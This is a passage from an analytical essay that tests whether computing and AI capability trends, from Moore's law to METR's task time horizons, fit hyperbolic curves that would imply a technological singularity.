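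### Four curves through the same data

Besides the hyperbola, Nagy and colleagues fitted an ordinary exponential, an exponential that changes its rate once, and the double exponential that the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil had proposed in 2001. They point out in *The singularity as a phase transition* that Kurzweil had also derived hyperbolic solutions. He dismissed them because infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, not because of the data.

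| Curve | Doubling time | Pole | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | no | 4 |
| Two-piece exponential | changes once | no | 6 |
| Double exponential | shrinks by the same percentage every year | no | 5 |
| Hyperbola | shrinks by the same amount every year | yes | 5 |

(Each count includes two parameters for the errors.)

An invented series shows how hard these curves are to tell apart. Suppose the doubling time falls steadily from 8 years in 1900 to 5.5 in 1950 and 3 in 2000, which puts the hyperbola's pole in 2060. The next table gives the number of doublings since 1900 for each curve. The double exponential and the two-piece exponential, which breaks in 1950, match the hyperbola in 1900, 1950 and 2000. The plain exponential matches it only in 1900 and 2000.

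| Curve | 1950 | 2000 | 2014 | 2025 | 2050 | Doubling time in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9.8 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 5.1 years |
| Two-piece exponential | 7.5 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 4.1 years |
| Double exponential | 7.5 | 19.6 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 2.6 years |
| Hyperbola | 7.5 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 55.5 | 1.8 years |

Between 1900 and 2000, performance rises about 800,000-fold, but the hyperbola and the double exponential never differ by more than about 15%. The hyperbola is only 1.7 times as high as the double exponential in 2014, and more than 75,000 times as high by 2050.

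With real data, a curve with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the points, so Nagy and colleagues compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. In a series of 20 points, each extra parameter adds 3.0 to the score, so adding one is worthwhile only if the better fit lowers the score by more than 3.0.

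The two-piece exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The hyperbola beat the double exponential in four of six. But the differences were small, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell from the data which of these three curves was right. They did reject the plain exponential in favour of both the hyperbola and the two-piece exponential.

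*The singularity as a phase transition*, an extended abstract, reports that the hyperbola fits better than Kurzweil's curve "more often than not". It doesn't mention the two-piece exponential, so a reader could think that the hyperbola, which has a pole, fits best.

### A steady bend or a single break?

The economist William Nordhaus had already concluded in 2007, using his own measures of processing speed, that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II", roughly when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this kind of reading. They quote a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people can tell almost any story by choosing the right segments of a curve, so they determined the date of the break by fitting the curve to the data, and they decline to interpret the resulting dates as technological revolutions.

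Still, a change of technology can produce this shape when the series contains only records. Suppose the performance of mechanical calculators doubled every six years and that of electronic computers every three, and the electronic machines took the lead in 1950. The record series then doubles every six years before 1950 and every three years afterwards, although neither technology's growth rate changed. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the doubling times in 1925 and 1975 would predict a singularity in 2025.

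The bias can only be toward acceleration, because among technologies that improve exponentially, a faster-improving one can overtake a slower one, but a slower one that has fallen behind never catches up. With four families of calculating machine, steady exponential progress within each could produce up to three upward bends in the record. Koh and Magee's observation that performance didn't jump when one technology displaced another is compatible with this, because the two perform equally well when one overtakes the other, and only the rate of improvement changes.

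The statistical case against the plain exponential is also a little weaker than it looks. Nagy and colleagues compared it with the two-piece version using a likelihood ratio test, whose usual form tends to give p-values that are too small when the break date is estimated from the data. The result also depends on their error model, which assumes that deviations from the trend fade with time, as they would if an exceptionally fast machine merely arrived a few years early.

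J. Doyne Farmer, who co-wrote the paper, later used a different model. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) model the costs of 53 technologies as random walks that tend to fall exponentially, with deviations that accumulate over time. If each year's growth had an independent random part with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the accumulated deviation after a century would have a standard deviation of 2, or a factor of about seven. Random walks like this often curve for decades by chance. The 2011 error model behaves in much the same way when ρ is very large, so it can partly allow for this chance curvature.

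### Moore's law

The best-known claim about progress in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors per unit of chip area doubled every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, whereas in hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House. Denning (2017) explains that House was describing the speed of computers, which also rose because of faster clocks (the signals that time a processor's steps).

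Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, disagrees with the common explanation that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which held because chip makers planned their investments around it. If that explanation were complete, we could learn little from the law about how technology grows without a published target. Magee found that Moore's prediction continued a trend in calculating performance that had already run for 50 years and seven orders of magnitude. He also counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and Moore's was the only one that anybody had predicted.

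Magee describes the measures as "noisy" exponentials. He thinks the simplest explanation is that engineers build on accumulated knowledge, so improvement is proportional to the level already reached, which is the case z = 0. This reasonably explains many decades of progress, but it assumes a proportionality that would not hold if growth were hyperbolic.

He also fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to Moore's original data. The curve matched a few early points, but its ceiling was below 10,000, and the actual figure had reached about a billion by 2008, at least 100,000 times higher. Both the logistic curve and the hyperbola have one more parameter than the exponential, and the hyperbola's extra parameter determines the singularity date.

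### What happened after the data ended?

The six data series typically end around 2005, according to *Going Beyond Moore's Law* (2011), a blog post on the study. Later data are a fairer test of the curves than any comparison of fits, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to match those data.

People need to agree on what "exponential" means before they can run such a test, and in an earlier argument they did not. In 2002 and 2003, Ilkka Tuomi criticised claims that computing had improved exponentially. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil had used could never have existed: a quarter-MIPS machine from 1967 that cost several million dollars, and a recent 1,000-MIPS machine that cost $2,000. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, concludes that the two men were talking past each other, since Tuomi used the word strictly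 and Kurzweil loosely. If "several million" means four million, performance per dollar improved eight-million-fold between Kurzweil's two machines. However, an exponential, a hyperbola and a two-piece exponential can all fit two points equally well.

The closest match to one of the original series is instructions per dollar. Rieber extended Koh and Magee's figures with data from computer-review websites and found that exponential growth continued to 2014, after adjusting for inflation. This fits an exponential whose rate changed decades earlier, but it is only weak evidence against the other curves. In the invented example above, the hyperbola is 3.8 times as high as the two-piece exponential in 2014. Rieber reports no formal comparison of curves, and a gentle bend could easily go unnoticed in nine extra years on a logarithmic chart.

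Physicists' purchasing records cover a longer period. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) tracks what a million dollars bought for a handful of particle physics experiments over three decades. The processing power it bought doubled every 1.3 years on average, and disk capacity grew at nearly the same pace. If the doubling time had been shrinking by 0.05 years a year, a million dollars would have bought only about a ninth as much at the midpoint as a constant doubling time implies. A gap that large should be easy to see on the chart, but a constant doubling time fits the records well. They are also consistent with a marked slowdown from about 2010.

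A doubling time of 1.3 years is also shorter than the two to four years Koh and Magee found over all their data. The measures aren't identical, and the physicists' sample is small and selective. But growth was faster in recent decades than over the full century and didn't obviously accelerate within those decades, which is more like a single break than a continuing approach to a pole.

Progress in computer memory has slowed. For 20 years, the capacity of new chips of DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, quadrupled every three years, which is a doubling time of 1.5 years. The doubling time rose to two years from 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar also slowed, and after 1990 so did the fall in the price of SRAM, a faster type of memory. Neither type is in Koh and Magee's storage series, so these figures don't test the fitted curves,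 but they do rule out the broader claim that all information technologies accelerate.

Magnetic disks do belong to those series. The price per gigabyte of hard disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat through the end of Rieber's data. None of the four curves accounts for such disruptions, and a series containing only record values would show this setback only as a gap.

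Clock speed followed a similar pattern for a different reason. It stopped improving exponentially in the early 2000s because faster chips produced more heat than they could withstand. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a projection of clock speeds to 2016, based on the chip industry's roadmap, but actual speeds fell well short. After clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, so the number of transistors kept rising exponentially. Rieber thinks focusing on computations per dollar is reasonable because most buyers don't care about a processor's design, but switching measures whenever an old one stalls will always make the trend look unbroken.

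### Better computers or more computers?

The total computing power of a country, a company or the world depends on performance per dollar and on how much money people spend:

total computing power = performance per dollar × spending on machines still in use

Growth rates therefore roughly add when the age of the machines stays about the same. If performance per dollar and spending both double every two years, total computing power doubles every year. If buyers then stop increasing their spending, the total doubles only every two years, even though technical progress hasn't changed. The same applies to a single supercomputer, which can be more powerful than its predecessor because it has better processors or because it has more of them.

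Growth in network bandwidth is ambiguous in the same way. In 1995 a forecaster predicted that deployed bandwidth would triple every year, and *What Next?*, a 1999 set of research goals for computing, reports that it seemed to be growing even faster. Telephone companies could increase deployed bandwidth by laying more cable as well as by using better cable, so it can't be compared directly with the performance of one line.

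Growth in the world's machine computing capacity has also accelerated. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a Substack essay, cites a 2011 estimate by two researchers that this capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time fell from 1.3 years to 1.1 and then to 1.0. A straight line through the first two doubling times reaches zero around 2036, but a line through the last two reaches it around 2068. Seven more years of faster-than-exponential growth thus delayed the apparent singularity by more than 30 years. The essay argues that actual growth can't keep up with the extrapolated trend, and points to how much computing performance money bought in 2023.

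A total can accelerate in this way even if every part of it grows exponentially. Suppose 90% of the world's computing power is in machines whose capacity doubles every two years, and the other 10% is in machines whose capacity doubles every year. At first the total doubles in about 1.8 years. After ten years the faster machines provide 78% of the total, and the doubling time is 1.1 years. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards one year but never falls below it, so the total grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite in a finite time.

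Spending may also affect performance per dollar, because manufacturers learn by producing. Wright's law states that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In a chart that Magee reproduces, price falls by about 35% with each doubling, and the fit is almost perfect. He still considers time the more fundamental variable. In a follow-up study, Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and a colleague (2013) compared such laws across many technologies. Erin Baker, an engineer not involved in the work, told MIT News (*How to predict the progress of technology*) that it was surprising how well both Wright's law and Moore's law fit past data.

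Wright's law and Moore's law can be hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to X^(−w), where X is cumulative production and w measures the speed of learning. If X grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially at rate wg, as Moore's law predicts. If g rises because new customers start buying computers, performance per dollar grows faster than exponentially. But it would reach infinity at a finite date only if cumulative production did, and factories can't make infinitely many machines.

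Research spending, by contrast, had no obvious effect on the pace. Magee reports that the integrated circuit industry spent $125 million on research and development in 1965 and $28 billion in 2004, more than 200 times as much, but he gives a single rate of improvement, 35% a year. Drug companies spent even more in 2004, $51 billion, but by his measure their products improved by less than 1% a year.

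## If computers help to improve computers, does a singularity follow?

People have always done the research behind better chips, and even a 200-fold rise in spending didn't obviously speed it up. If computers did the research, each improvement would also provide more or faster computers to work on the next one. This is a different route to a pole from the one in the combinatorial models, where progress accelerates because inventors have more components to combine. Here, progress would accelerate even if the number of combinations didn't matter.

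### Early equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a cost of computing that halved every four years, thanks to a community of at most several thousand computer scientists. He then imagined machines of human ability joining them. Let c be the size of this community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both as multiples of their starting values:

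dc/dt = sx

d(ln x)/dt = kc, with k = (ln 2)/4 = 0.173

Here s is yearly spending on machines. At s = 1, a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices. The first equation means that a constant budget adds more machines each year as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a community twice as large cuts costs twice as fast. Together they give

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + s

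which has a pole for any positive s. Solomonoff puts it after 4.62 years for s = 1, 11.11 years for s = 0.1 and 21.51 years for s = 0.01. (Exact solutions are about a tenth of a year shorter.) Spending a hundred times less therefore delays the pole less than fivefold.

He estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on corresponds to s = 0.1, so the pole would come around 2036 if someone had also written the software for human-level machines by 2025.

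Solomonoff didn't believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that such infinities usually show where equations break down, and he expected growth of "at least 100" times in those 11 years. But even that estimate requires the equations to hold almost until the pole. With s = 0.1, the community only doubles in the first five and a half years, is about 12 times its original size after ten, and reaches 100 times only six weeks before the pole. By then the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks.

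The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result with fewer assumptions. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each equal addition to knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

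dW/dt = e^W

V = 1/(1 − t)

The pole is at t = 1, which would be 2.9 years after the machines took over if computer speed was doubling every two years at that point. Bellina and colleagues derived the same equation as the one for W for combinations of every size, with the number of items in place of knowledge, so two unrelated mechanisms can produce the same curve.

In a later version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec recalls his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then shows that any exponent above 1 is enough.

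The appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the hyperbolic solutions, which he rejected for two reasons. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world, and past trends seemed to him to match a double exponential. Neither reason is strong. A double exponential also outgrows any finite supply of matter and energy, only later, and the hyperbola fitted most of Nagy and colleagues' computing series slightly better.

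Kurzweil preferred a model in which growth is proportional to W log W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University gives an example of how this could arise. If each AI researcher benefits slightly from the others' work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of their number, total progress follows this law and does not become infinite in a finite time.

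In an early mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, though he had presented similar equations himself. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating so many computers and people. The person who replied to him was harsher, saying that people who wrote down such equations were trying to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

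### How strong must the feedback be?

That research offers a more flexible model. It is the equation Jones used for the growth of ingredients, now applied to the level of a technology:

dA/dt = cR^a·A^φ

Here, A could be computing power per dollar or the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At a = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress per year, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how earlier progress affects later progress. At φ = 1, a given effort always yields the same percentage improvement. Below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

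As in Jones's model, constant research effort gives a pole only when φ is above 1. But if a fixed stock of computers does all the research, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c′A^(a+φ)

The feedback exponent is therefore z = a + φ − 1, and there is a pole whenever a + φ is above 1. Solomonoff and Moravec both assumed that a and φ equal 1, which makes the sum 2. Solomonoff suspected that a is above 1 for machines, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas much better than separate people.

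Suppose a = 0.6 and A initially doubles every two years. If φ = 0.2, then z = −0.2 and there is no pole, but if φ = 0.6, then z = 0.2 and the pole comes after 14.4 years.

| Year | Constant human effort, φ = 0.2 | Computers do the research, φ = 0.2 | Exponential growth | Computers do the research, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 32 | 368 |
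| 14 | 7.3 | 29.7 | 128 | 44 million |
| 20 | 10.5 | 77 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |

Even when φ = 0.2, feedback improves the technology 77-fold over twenty years, compared with about tenfold without it, although the doubling time lengthens from two years to nearly five. So even if AI speeds up AI research, and the effect is important, growth need not be exponential, let alone lead to a singularity.

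An equivalent condition is that a/(1 − φ) must be above 1, which means that in the long run, each doubling of research effort must produce more than one doubling of the technology. Magee's figures for integrated circuits allow a crude check. From 1965 to 2004, research spending doubled 7.8 times and performance about 17 times, or roughly 2.2 doublings of performance per doubling of spending. Adjusting the spending for inflation would raise this ratio.

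Taken at face value, this puts chips well above the threshold. But the money also paid for laboratories, equipment and trial production, and chip makers benefited from research that others funded. Faster computers would supply only one of these inputs.

### What weakens the feedback?

Equipment can remove the pole even when returns to research are good. Suppose that effort depends on both computing and equipment, with R = A^s·E^(1−s), where E is the amount of equipment and s is the weight of computing. If E stays fixed, then

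z = as + φ − 1

With a and φ both at 0.6, the pole remains only if s is above two-thirds. At s = 0.5, z falls to −0.1. Experiments and factories can therefore remove the pole without halting research, because they prevent effort from rising in proportion to computing. If the equipment also multiplied as the technology improved, the pole could return.

Tasks that only people can do set a harder limit. If a project takes ten months and one of those months needs a person, the project will still take at least a month, however much computers shorten the other nine. Research can then go at most ten times faster. After that, effort is effectively constant, so there is no pole for any φ up to 1. The limit would disappear only if machines took over the last human task as well.

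φ falls as ideas get harder to find. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the technology would move from the last column of the table to the one with no pole. No one could predict this change from data collected while ideas were still easy to find.

### How long does one improvement take?

These equations are continuous, so an improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. Ord argues that this makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time". If this time has a fixed minimum, there is no pole, for the same reason that the TAP equation has none when its steps have a fixed length.

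He proves that a model with separate cycles has a singularity exactly when the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to infinity. The sizes of the individual improvements matter surprisingly little. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so A is finite at every date. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity after about a hundred years.

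The same reasoning applies when faster computers do the research on their successors. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the research cycles take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit. Ord credits Moravec with this discovery. It means that the singularity doesn't depend on Moore's law being exponential, though it does depend on cycles becoming arbitrarily short.

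A singularity seems very unlikely to follow. Ord estimates that a new AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but that improving the main phase of a model's training takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process takes decades. The fast changes improve only a small part of the system, so they should soon stop producing gains unless the slow ones keep up.

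A minimum generation time prevents a singularity but still allows very rapid growth. Suppose each cycle improves A by 20%, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles fit into ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, growth accelerates for about 9.2 years and then settles at a ninefold increase per year. At ten years, when the singularity would have occurred, A is about 400 times its starting level.

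Ord expects something like exponential growth at the pace of human research, then a period of acceleration as AI shortens the cycles, then a faster exponential, and finally a plateau. He also stresses that the absence of a singularity wouldn't make the process safe. If AI merely made research ten times faster, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

The plateau may be impossible to foresee. Suppose that A starts at 1 and follows a hyperbola with a pole at year 10, except that its growth rate is multiplied by (1 − A/K), so that it levels off at K = 1 million. When A reaches 10,000, it is growing only 1% more slowly than the pure hyperbola does at that level, and less than nine hours remain until the pole date. A hyperbola can therefore describe nearly all the observable history of an S-curve. The fit doesn't show whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million times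 the current level, a difference that matters a great deal.

### Can measurements reveal a pole in advance?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the question into tests that companies could run on their own records. Their main result concerns a capability I that always grows at least as fast as bI^p, where b is a positive constant. If p is above 1, capability reaches infinity no later than

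T = I(0)^(1−p)/(b(p − 1))

For example, if I(0) = 1, b = 0.1 a year and p = 1.5, the singularity is at most 20 years away. If growth is no faster than proportional to I, there is no singularity.

They also ask what could keep p that high. If capability gains depend on computing with exponent α and on algorithmic efficiency with exponent γ, they find that growth is singular only when α + γ is above 1, which is much like the condition on a + φ. Investment can cause runaway growth only if it has increasing returns, so that doubling the capital more than doubles the new capital it generates, and only if the starting point is high enough.

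Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from the slope of growth against capability on logarithmic scales. Their theorem is mathematically sound, but this test is much weaker because it covers only a limited range of capability, while the theorem needs the inequality to hold at every future level. Ord makes the same objection to all such estimates. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in equal steps, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a pole.

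The choice of scale can also reverse the result. In the example with z = 0.2, the slope is always 1.2 if people measure A itself. If they measure its logarithm, the slope is below 1 for the first nine of the 14 years, and the test would wrongly indicate no danger of a singularity. This matters because the standard capability measure that Jafari and colleagues propose is based on logarithms of error rates.

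Physical limits rule out infinite computing speed for conventional machines but leave a lot of room for improvement. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits per second. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives figures for a desktop computer that work out at 7.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation, about 2.6 billion times the minimum for one bit at room temperature. Each operation handles many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that, though still large.

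### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus mainly asks whether better computers would make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He notes that people "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones. In his model, computers are a form of capital that gets more productive at a constant rate, and they don't speed up research. Growth still accelerates if firms can easily replace labour with computing, because firms use more and more computing until computers produce nearly everything, including more computers.

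In his simulation, the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year and labour is constant. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another, is 1.25, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Economic growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages grow by 200% a year.

Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but output stays finite at every date. Once capital earns almost all income, economic growth equals the 10% yearly rise in capital's productivity plus the growth rate of the capital stock. That second rate doubles about every seven years. If it starts at 3% a year, economic growth rises from 13% to 16%, 22% and 34% at seven-year intervals, and output follows roughly a double exponential. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a model that does have a pole, a date at which output becomes infinite. In that model, the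 economy accumulates data that make capital more productive, instead of receiving the productivity gains from outside. Data or capital alone would produce only finite growth, but together they produce a pole because each speeds up the accumulation of the other.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. He derived six tests from his model and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of these tests, drops the others and adds new ones. The table shows his results and the lab's ratings as of 1 July 2026.

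| Expected sign of a singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | ambiguous | not included: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | positive, but about a century away | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | negative | not included: could go either way |
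| Information capital's share of all capital rises | positive, but over a century away | mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity gains are missing from official statistics | negative | not included: hard to measure |

The clearest evidence against a singularity was productivity. US growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. But capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, which is consistent with an approaching singularity. At that pace it would reach 80%, where growth takes off in the simulation, around 2100.

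The published version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared after several more years of progress in AI, and the Stanford lab quotes its conclusion that the singularity "is not near". According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, four of the six predictions have the wrong sign.

The tests are better at describing the present than at predicting a date. Nordhaus got 2100 by extending a straight line, although his model predicts that capital's share will accelerate. The tests also measure effects on the whole economy, which could appear long after AI had begun to speed up its own development. His negative result on the capital-output test may not count against a singularity. The Stanford lab dropped that test because sufficiently productive machines would raise output faster than capital, which would lower the ratio of capital to output.

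The lab rates six of its 12 current indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have long been rising. Because the lab compares recent values with the level in 2010, a trend that began long before modern AI can be rated strong evidence just by continuing. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct signs, show no break.

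Some economists think AI is already contributing a lot to productivity. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers this from rising output and falling employment in US information and communication industries. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, explains why such figures are hard to interpret. Growth in US labour input through 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. New technology could cause this, but so could firms that had kept too many workers after the pandemic and were now cutting hours.

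A productivity boom wouldn't show that research has a feedback loop either. Trammell and Korinek (2023) separate the two effects in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If AI automated all production, machines could build more machines and growth would be much faster. If AI also automated research, machines could improve themselves as well, and growth would accelerate.

### How strong is the loop in AI research?

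AI systems already do some of this work. Ord lists better training algorithms, more efficient matrix multiplication (the basic operation of neural networks), code for new AI systems, and automated experiments. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add improved circuits for production chips, and think it plausible that AI systems are already producing training data for their successors. So the loop exists, but we can't infer the sign of z from that. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", and that nobody knows when frictions will slow it.

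They also collect estimates of how fast the inputs to AI have grown over the past decade.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 17% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 38% |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | 45% |
| All three combined | about 11 times | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. Together, these give the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues round this growth down to tenfold a year. Spending is the second-largest part, and it can grow 2.5-fold a year only while investors keep funding it, however much AI helps with research.

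The feedback should appear first in algorithmic efficiency. If AI had been doing all the research, with a z of 0.2, efficiency that began by tripling each year would have reached the pole within a decade. Even growth by only the observed factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, should have raised the growth rate ninefold. Genewein and colleagues instead describe steady exponential progress, though they allow that it may be accelerating, and some estimates put the recent pace at sixfold a year or more.

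This is good evidence that the loop wasn't closed during that decade, which nobody disputes, since people did nearly all the work. It doesn't rule out a positive z once AI does the work. Faster progress now wouldn't prove that z is positive either, because AI companies have also been hiring researchers and buying computers, and both would raise R even without better AI.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to know how much effort went into each improvement, how much of it came from AI, and how the remaining human work limited the pace. Ord suggests leading AI companies should also report their generation times, especially for the main training phase and for the later phase, when models practise on tasks with checkable answers. If these times stopped falling while AI's share of the work kept rising, that would suggest the loop had reached a minimum cycle length, even if each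 new model were a bigger improvement than the last.

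## Do measures of AI capability point to a singularity?

If AI were already speeding up its own development strongly enough to produce a pole, the doubling time of AI capability would be shrinking steadily. Two data series can help check this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the time horizons of leading models, and the research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on both sped up around 2024, but it is much less clear that it has kept speeding up since.

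### From task lengths to a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about an hour, and another, making a trading simulator run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

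METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful time for a task, it generally relies on an estimate. Only 96 of the 162 tasks that take a minute or longer have measured lengths, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

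p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. With h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, a model would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

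To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

### A shrinking doubling time or one change of pace?

METR published these doubling times in January 2026.

| Models released | 228 tasks | Original 170 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 165 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 days |

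(The first figure for the 228 tasks reuses old measurements for the three models from before 2023.)

Because the periods overlap, a single change of pace can produce the steady fall in doubling times in either column, so the fall doesn't establish that the doubling time is heading to zero. If horizons doubled every 220 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 156 days since 2019, 112 days since 2023 and 90 days since 2024.

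Separate periods are more informative. The next table compares individual models, using METR's January horizons and the GPT-2 figure from Kwa and colleagues.

| Period | Models | Horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to March 2023 | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 days |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | a later GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 days |
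| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

The doubling time roughly halved and then barely changed. METR's figure of 89 days is lower partly because its trend starts in 2024, just after a slow stretch. A straight line through the first two doubling times reaches zero in 2028 and predicts about 85 days for the third period. A line through the last two doesn't reach zero until the 2050s.

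That looks like a single change of pace, but the data are too noisy to be sure. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even if the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were exact, the last doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, a range that includes the hyperbola's 85 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four. These are longer than 89 days, but they cover different periods and success rates, so they don't establish a slowdown. They also don't show the doubling time continuing to shrink, as a hyperbola requires.

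A single change also has a plausible cause. Around 2024, AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. Kwa and colleagues also thought that this training might give a one-time boost, but on balance they expected it to speed up the trend.

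### Where the measurements run out

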